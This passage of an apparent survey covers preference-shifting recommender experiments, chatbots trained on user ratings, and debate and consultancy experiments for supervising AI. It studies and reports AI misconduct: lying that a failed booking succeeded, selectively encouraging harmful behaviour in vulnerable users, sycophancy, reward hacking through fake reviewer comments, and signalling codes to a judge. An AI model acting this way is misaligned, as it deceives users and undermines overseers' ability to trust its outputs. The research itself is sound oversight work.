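Riggable learning can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child one point whatever the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. Until it asked, it could count the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points but earned −0.1 by the correct goal.

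A feed that learns tastes from clicks is riggable if people come to like what they see. Suppose it can show a new user either cooking or gossip first, users come to prefer whichever they see first, and gossip holds their attention longer. Starting with gossip then produces a user who prefers gossip, and judging by the clicks, the feed will have matched the user's taste. If tastes were fixed, the user's early clicks would reveal them, but the feed's first choice could not change them.

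Armstrong and colleagues show that any such process can become uninfluenceable if it aims at the goal it would have learned under some fixed policy. The feed would then serve the tastes users would have had if, for example, it had shown them a standard mix. Nobody can observe those tastes in a person who saw something else, so engineers would have to estimate them, perhaps from a comparison group. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

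### Randomized experiments on real platforms

None of the results on shifting or rigging so far involve real users. Field experiments can show whether a change in a feed alters what people do or think, but they seldom show whether the ranking program gained from the change.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied missing feedback on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of users, until one had appeared in the user's feed. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the boost changed very little of what people saw.

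Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app late at night and 2.18 percent more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after the boost ended, while the overall increase faded after about six weeks. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which uses a different system, or on people who never opened the app at night.

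The researchers think this happened because the ranking program had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence by accident, as random placement would have done for item B. In the following weeks, the boosted group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and relatively fewer about books and current affairs. The gains were largest in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before.

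This explanation is an inference, because the experiment randomized the boost but not the program's later learning. In almost every category, users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown. This is consistent with the feed matching their tastes better, but also with their tastes having changed. The case also shows why people disagree about which shifts are harmful. From the platform's side, the program had corrected an error about what its users liked, even though the campaign was meant to get those users to go to bed.

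The clearest recent evidence that a feed can change people's opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. They worked without the company's cooperation and paid participants to keep their assigned setting.

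| Outcome (in standard deviations) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the platform | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |

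Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, and turning it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. An algorithmic feed can therefore keep affecting what people see after they stop using it.

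The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on come only from the about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. They had chosen that setting and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also apply to only one platform in one summer, under one owner's ranking rules. They show that the feed changed opinions, but not that the algorithm promoted these posts because changed opinions bring more clicks.

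If a feed affects how much people use a platform, it also affects whose clicks the platform learns from. The study provides limited evidence that feeds affect use. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 82 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election mostly found no effect on attitudes. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports similar null results for showing people less from politically like-minded sources and for showing them fewer reshared posts. Gauthier and colleagues think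 the asymmetry they found may partly explain these results, because the chronological-feed experiment removed the algorithm from people who had already used it for years. That is plausible, but nobody has run the opposite experiment on Facebook or Instagram. On X, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on partisanship or polarization.

Researchers have also tested something close to Carroll and colleagues' random baseline on real users. In the experiment described in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a platform showed some users posts drawn at random from everything in their language. This changed the feed a lot for people with extreme preferences about toxic content but only a little for people near the average, which matters if engineers want to treat a random feed as neutral.

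### Chat models trained on users' ratings

When people rate a chatbot's replies, the model that does the work also controls what they see of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

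In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Here, actual training produced the hidden installation failure that Lang and colleagues describe in their model.

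In another setting, users described problems such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when these users were just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. An evaluator who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

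The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a model judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people rate this way.

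Evidence from real users shows milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict these hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly for hearts. Across those versions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

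They then trained models with different weights on the predicted hearts, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and randomly assigned real users to the resulting models.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

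The smaller gain is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent. The larger one is well established, but it amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Both models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The most heavily trained model therefore began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. Safety scores also fell somewhat, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

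Other behaviour that people rate highly may be harder to recognize as a problem than goodbyes are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which an assistant's replies might undermine a user's own judgment. Users who rated these conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average. This correlation doesn't show what training on the ratings would do, but it suggests that the training signal would favour such replies.

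OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

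The review before the release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the model in a randomized test and appeared to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the ratings are good.

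## Adding an opposing selector in image experiments

A frozen judge can't adjust to a selector that searches for views the judge overrates. Adding a second selector with the opposite reward may help, because it can show the judge what the first one leaves out. In the 20-report example, this protected the evaluator only when each side could show enough reports. Image experiments test the idea on trained judges, using pictures whose true labels the researchers know.

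### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a judge who has followed the exchange picks the winner. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer an agent gives at the start.

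The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In the paper's example, two agents are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures, because each agent uses its turn for the point most likely to win. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

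### From one prover to two

Irving and colleagues show what such a game could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. They then ask which questions the program can settle with different kinds of help from agents with unlimited computing power.

| Help the judge receives | Questions it can settle | Complexity class |
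|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One agent shows it a proof | Those with a short proof that it can check | NP |
| Two agents alternate for polynomially many turns | Those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. In symbols, a debate settles whether

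∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

is true. Here *H* is the judge, *q* is the question and each *x* is a statement. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. With a single agent, only the first "there is" (∃) remains, and nobody looks for the reply that would defeat it.

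The paper's example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second count again, and she says there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the claim about 15–16. Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and the judge checks that number.

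The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. A range of a million numbers would take only 20 halvings. If Alice's total is false, her total for at least one of the halves must be false too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If her total is true, he can't win.

This method would also help in the 20-report example. One agent could claim that 14 of the 20 reports name A, and the other could challenge whichever half of the record had a wrong count. At most five halvings would narrow the disagreement to a single report, which the evaluator could read. The evaluator could then rely on the count as if it had read all 20 reports.

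### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Irving and colleagues don't know whether human judges are good enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. The proof also assumes that the agents play perfectly, since Bob can't refute a false count unless he can find the false half. Later work has relaxed the requirement of perfect play. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes "doubly-efficient" protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from using exponentially more.

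Anything the agents reveal from the record must also be true. As Irving and colleagues put it, two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the billing example, the judge would have to get each disputed log entry from storage that neither debater can edit. If a debater could forge the last entry, the judge would reach a false verdict even after a careful debate.

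Randomness causes a further problem. Suppose Alice claims to have simulated a process that involves chance, such as a month of customer orders. She could pick the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob can't point to any false step. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tested part of the proposal on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel each. The researchers assigned one agent to argue for the true digit and the other to lie. Both agents chose their pixels by searching thousands of possible continuations and using the judge to evaluate them.

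In the main version, the agents committed to their digits before revealing anything, and the judge chose the digit it scored higher. In the other version, the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table averages results over which agent moved first.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent wins, no commitment | Honest agent wins, with commitment |
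|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With commitment, the judge was far more accurate with six pixels chosen by opponents than with six random ones, even though a liar had picked half of the chosen pixels. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels and between two in the debate. But the liar also had an advantage, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest agent if any of them worked.

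If the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, it could begin by making a 3 look like an 8, then switch to a 5 if the honest agent blocked that. Commitment prevents the switch, so the honest agent has to refute only one lie at a time.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the same work, suggests that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Still, the agents could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This may be because they could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest agent couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a line. Likewise, a debater who can quote only log entries has no direct way to show that a test never ran.

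### When the decisive evidence doesn't fit

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed games like this mathematically. In their "feature debate", each agent reveals *N* true facts. The judge is a naive evaluator, which updates its beliefs correctly except that it ignores how the agents chose the facts. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, debate leads to the truth, because either agent can reveal all the relevant facts alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, debate can fail completely.

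Suppose a program is correct only if it passes ten tests, and each agent can show the judge nine items. The program passes all ten tests. The honest agent shows nine passes, and its opponent shows nine irrelevant log entries. If the judge gives the tenth test a 50% chance of passing, it remains undecided. A sceptical judge would infer, as in the unravelling argument, that the opponent would have shown a failed test if there had been one, and would correctly approve the program.

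Other questions are hard even for a judge who thinks this way. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of switches is on, one hidden switch makes all the others useless. An agent can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the other must use a turn to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by running it again with the order of speakers reversed. If this greatly changes who wins, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. In the digit game without commitment, the honest agent won 67.4 percent of six-pixel games when it moved first and 81.5 percent when it moved second. With commitment, the gap shrank to three percentage points.

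### Comparing an opponent with a single selector

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the opponent. A single agent choosing all six pixels, an arrangement researchers call consultancy, might have done as well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used consultancy as a baseline for debate, with a single expert arguing for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that assigning answers can make consultancy look artificially weak, since a consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

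A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, lets the agent choose its own answer. It uses three collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST digits, items of clothing (FashionMNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each collection, removing simple statistical differences between classes to make the task harder for simple classifiers. They divide every image into 36 cells and show the judge four, which gives 58,905 possible views.

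In consultancy, the agent picks the class and four cells that together get the highest score from the judge. In debate, the agent commits to a class, then takes turns choosing cells with an opponent that tries to lower the judge's score for that class. The study measures *selection accuracy*, which is how often the agent commits to the right class, and *judge accuracy*, which is how often the class the judge rates most likely is right.

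### Limiting the search with quantilizers

The study varies selection pressure with quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the options from a trusted distribution and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always taking the best. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most ten times that of picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most a hundred times. These limits hold because a quantilizer can make any option at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

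Suppose one view in 1,000 fools the judge. A selector that picks at random from the top-scoring 10 percent of views will show such a view at most 1 percent of the time, and one that picks at random from the top 1 percent will show it at most 10 percent of the time. A selector that always takes the highest-scoring view might show it every time. In the billing company example, a draft picked at random from the four highest-scoring of the eight would omit the failed test about 20 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the highest-scoring draft.

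The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution, so if ordinary summaries often omit failed tests, a quantilizer's may omit them too. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary options tend to have very good or very bad results.

In the image study, all views start out equally likely. At the weakest setting, the two protocols are identical, and the agent commits to the class with the highest average score over all possible views. At the strongest setting, the agents make the best possible moves against the judge.

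### Results with a frozen judge

The judge was trained on random four-cell views and then frozen. The table shows selection accuracy, except in the second column, which gives the judge's own accuracy on one random view. "Debate" refers to the version in which the sides take turns, one cell at a time.

| Images | Judge with one random view | Weakest selector | Strongest consultancy | Strongest debate | Classifier that sees the whole image |
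|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy became less accurate on all six sets of images as the selector grew stronger, losing 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. The strongest consultant looks for the view that makes the judge most confident, and with 58,905 views to search, that view often supports a wrong class. On whitened clothing, the consultant's answer was right less often than the judge's guess from one random view.

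Debate's accuracy stayed close to that of the weakest selector. At full strength, debate ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above that selector. When the researchers picked the best strength for debate on each set, debate was ahead by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on the original digits and less than one point on the other four sets. So the opponent prevented nearly all the damage from strong selection, but added little to what the judge could already do without any selection.

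The weakest selector does well because it runs the judge on every possible view and averages the scores, so every cell of the image contributes. This is like judging retrieved documents separately and then combining the verdicts. The selector is "weak" only in that it doesn't search for a persuasive view. Its 58,905 readings per case would be impractical with a judge that needs more compute.

Judge accuracy, by contrast, first rose and then fell as the consultant grew stronger on five of the six sets. With whitened digits, it rose from 58.0 percent with random views to a peak of 79.5 percent, then dropped to 72.0 percent at full strength. A moderate search mostly found more informative cells, but it increasingly found the judge's errors as it became more extreme.

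In debate, a stronger opponent made the agent's answers more accurate but made the judge less accurate, because the opponent chose half the cells to mislead the judge about the agent's class. On whitened digits at full strength, the debating agent was right 93.3 percent of the time, but the judge, looking at the four cells, was right only 75.8 percent of the time. With each protocol at its best strength, the judge was more accurate under consultancy than under debate on four of the six sets.

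The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main result because developers would use the trained agent's answers. The billing company acts on the judge's verdict, so it should give more weight to judge accuracy.

### Results with judges trained on the protocol

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed, because training it alongside the agents would require the true answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody has them. The 2026 study argues for training the judge anyway as an experiment, because the theory assumes a judge that knows how the agents choose their evidence. In these runs, the agents select a view against the current judge, the judge takes one training step towards the true class, and the agents search again.

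The researchers tried three rules for the opponent. Under the first, it could only criticize the agent's answer. Under the second, it committed to its own answer right after the agent did, and under the third, it did so after both sides had revealed all the cells. The table shows judge accuracy on the original digits, with each side choosing two cells at once.

| Protocol | Judge sees only the cells | Judge also sees the agents' answers |
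|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Debate, opponent only criticizes | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Debate, opponent answers early | 58.4% | 94.0% |
| Debate, opponent answers last | 87.8% | 94.1% |

Consultancy now did about as well as the best debates, or better. On whitened clothing, where the frozen judge had done badly, consultancy reached 75.5 percent when the judge could see the answers, and the three debate rules reached between 75.3 and 76.1 percent. Debates in which the sides alternated single cells did worse, at 65 to 68 percent. The researchers have no clear explanation. A limited search may be part of the reason, since it covered only about 0.09 percent of the possible sequences in those debates.

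A stronger search had made the consultant's answers worse with a frozen judge, but it helped once the judge had learned to account for the selection. In a separate set of runs on whitened clothing images, consultancy was right 73.5 percent of the time when the agent compared 324 views per image and 76.6 percent when it compared 1,296.

When the judge could see the agent's answer, it learned to accept that answer nearly every time. The agent still had an incentive to answer correctly, because the judge had learned to score answers low when the cells contradicted them. But this incentive applies only to errors that the judge can recognize from four cells.

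The 58.4 percent in the table comes from a flaw in the symmetric rule, under which the opponent answers early. The agent's reward is the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the opponent's. If the agent's answer is strong, the opponent does best by giving the same one. The difference is then zero whatever cells they show, so neither side has a reason to choose informative ones. The judge was slightly less accurate than one that saw random cells, although the agents' answers were right 93.8 percent of the time. Developers who checked only the answers would not have noticed that the evidence had become useless. In the second column, the judge could avoid the problem by copying the answer.

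Making the opponent answer last fixes this, because the opponent can then no longer cancel the contest before anyone reveals a cell. The researchers prefer this ordering to a ban on identical answers, since nobody can reliably tell whether two answers to an open question really differ.

The researchers also trained 13 judges to predict whether the agent's answer was correct, instead of which class the image belonged to. For ten of these judges, the agents' answers ended up right about 10 percent of the time, which is chance, even though the judge's training error fell steadily. If the agents guess at random, a judge that gives every answer a 10 percent chance of being right is well calibrated, and it gives the agents no incentive to do anything else.

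### An opponent as a brake on exploitation

The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the agent away from the rare views that fool a frozen judge. They conclude that it didn't let the judge answer harder questions, which the complexity argument predicts it would. Two results support this. Debate hardly beat the average over all views, and its large advantage over consultancy disappeared once training had made the judge harder to exploit.

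The agents searched every possible view against the frozen judge but compared only 1,296 candidates per image against the trained judges, because the judge changed at every step and a full search would have been too slow. Some of consultancy's recovery with trained judges may therefore come from the weaker search.

The experiments also leave out much of what should make debate work. The prime-counting game depends on claims that an opponent can narrow down, but agents in the image game can only reveal cells. When the researchers added a minimal form of argument by letting agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell, the agents mostly used it to repeat the answer the judge could already see, and accuracy hardly changed. Agents that argue in language can make real claims, including false ones.

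These agents also lacked the kind of knowledge advantage over the judge that a capable AI system might have, because they had no classifier of their own and chose every move by running the judge on possible views. An agent that can recognize the image independently could help a judge more, or find better ways to mislead it.

The helpful agent could also use a code to pass the answer to a trained judge, even with an opponent present. Wäldchen and colleagues describe records that are pairs of neighbouring numbers. Every number appears in one record of each class, so no number on its own is evidence for either class. If the helpful agent always shows the smaller number, the judge can work out the pair and its class, whatever the opponent shows.

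The strong result for random selection, the weakest selector, probably depends on the task. Four random cells of a digit usually contain some useful information, and the average over all views usually favours the right class. Random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it, and a judge that averaged over them might consistently favour the wrong answer. Random selection may therefore be a much weaker alternative to debate for long documents and logs than it was for these images.

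## Running debates in text with human and model judges

Debaters in a text debate can lie, so the judge needs a way to tell evidence from assertion. Many experiments use quotations for this. Two debaters read a story that the judge hasn't seen, argue for different answers to a question about it, and support their claims with short excerpts. The judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote, so the debaters select the evidence as well as argue from it.

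### Quoting from a story the judge can't read

The earliest experiments of this kind found no benefit from arguing, although their judges could also look at the source text briefly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Writers argued for the right answer to each question and for a tempting wrong one, and attached up to three excerpts to each argument. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer with the story on screen. They did worst when they saw only the story and best when they also saw the excerpts without the arguments.

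In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to each argument and allowed judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time when they saw the story and the excerpts, and 72.2 percent of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

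Debate did better when the researchers hid the story completely from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. They also needed less evidence in debates, where debaters revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 percent for consultants. The researchers suggest that debaters can rely less on quotations because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent leaves it unchallenged.

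Judges made mistakes for different reasons in the two protocols. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while in 46 percent of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had left important evidence unused. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated the same quotations, and it argued so badly for wrong answers that judges easily caught it.

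Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had each GPT-4-Turbo debater or consultant draft 16 versions of its argument and submit the most persuasive. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct answer from two options.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
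| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they optimized the arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Optimization helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. Stronger search on both sides improved the verdicts in these debates, whereas in the image experiments with a frozen judge, an opponent mostly just prevented harm.

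This depended on a tool that marked each quotation as verified if its words exactly matched the story. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Verifying a quote proves only that the words are in the text. In one example from Parrish and colleagues, the question is what an alien ship most wants. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The story contains no bounty hunters, but no excerpt can show their absence. An opponent can point it out, and the judge then has to decide whom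 to believe.

### When the judge can read everything

An opponent in a hidden-story debate can help the judge by supplying evidence and by explaining what it means. A judge who can read the story needs only the explanation. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a model judge with access to the whole story was right 92.5 percent of the time without debate, so debate could add at most 7.5 points, compared with the 28 it added for a judge without the story. This probably explains some of the early null results, since those judges had the story on screen with the best excerpts beside it.

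Even a judge that can see a whole program may miss the bug. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps in such cases. A strong model writes a program for a competition problem or solves a visual logic puzzle, then argues for its answer. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker judge, which sees the full problem and answer, decides whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its answer and there is no critic.

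The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and counted how often they contained its own reasoning instead of repeating the other models' statements.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
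|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less on its own once a critic was present, and tended to report the critic's disagreement as if it were evidence in itself.

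Every model in the study was better at checking an answer than at producing one, including those in the two pairings that didn't improve. That advantage alone therefore doesn't ensure improvement, which depends on whether the critic can spot errors that the judge would miss.

Five pairings can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three and neither held in the other two. The three pairings that improved were also the most capable. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the largest gain on code shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that the same three pairings also improve on mathematics, and describes the requirement as a minimum level of judge capability.

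Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges in the three successful pairings, 94 to 99 percent of verdicts stayed the same. For code, they also tested whether extra computation explained the gain by replacing the critic with a second consultant, but the second consultant helped less. For an evaluator that needs one verdict per case, a single independent critique may be enough.

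### Training a model against a critic

Those experiments all used models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with known answers. The same model acts as the generator, which writes a solution, and the critic, which argues that a solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The known answers do not affect the rewards and are used only to measure the results.

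In the comparison run without a critic, the generator quickly learned to exploit the judge by adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or another reviewer. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

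With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the generator kept its accuracy once it had reached its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a generator trained directly on the known answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of the gap that the weak judge had caused. This sounds larger than it is, since the gain was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. If nobody has the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

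Simpler remedies failed in the same setting. Asking the judge to compare two solutions sped up the reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. Debate is slower than training without a critic, because only half of each batch trains the solutions and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

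The researchers also gave the generator a prompt telling it to produce wrong answers, to see whether the reward would override it. With the critic in place, the generator learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the same accuracy as usual. As they acknowledge, this is a mild test, because a prompted goal is easier to train away than a learned one.

It is less clear whether the critic itself has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 with best-of-*n* selection instead of training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model acting as judge scored every combination. On programming problems, picking the solution the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw no critiques, but raised it when the judge first read an ordinary critique of each solution. Searching for the most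 damaging critique instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator worked no better than using no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because selection among 50 solutions puts far less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which the generator can learn tricks that an unchanging critic fails to catch. Arcadia Alignment also says that its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

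### Critics that exploit the judge

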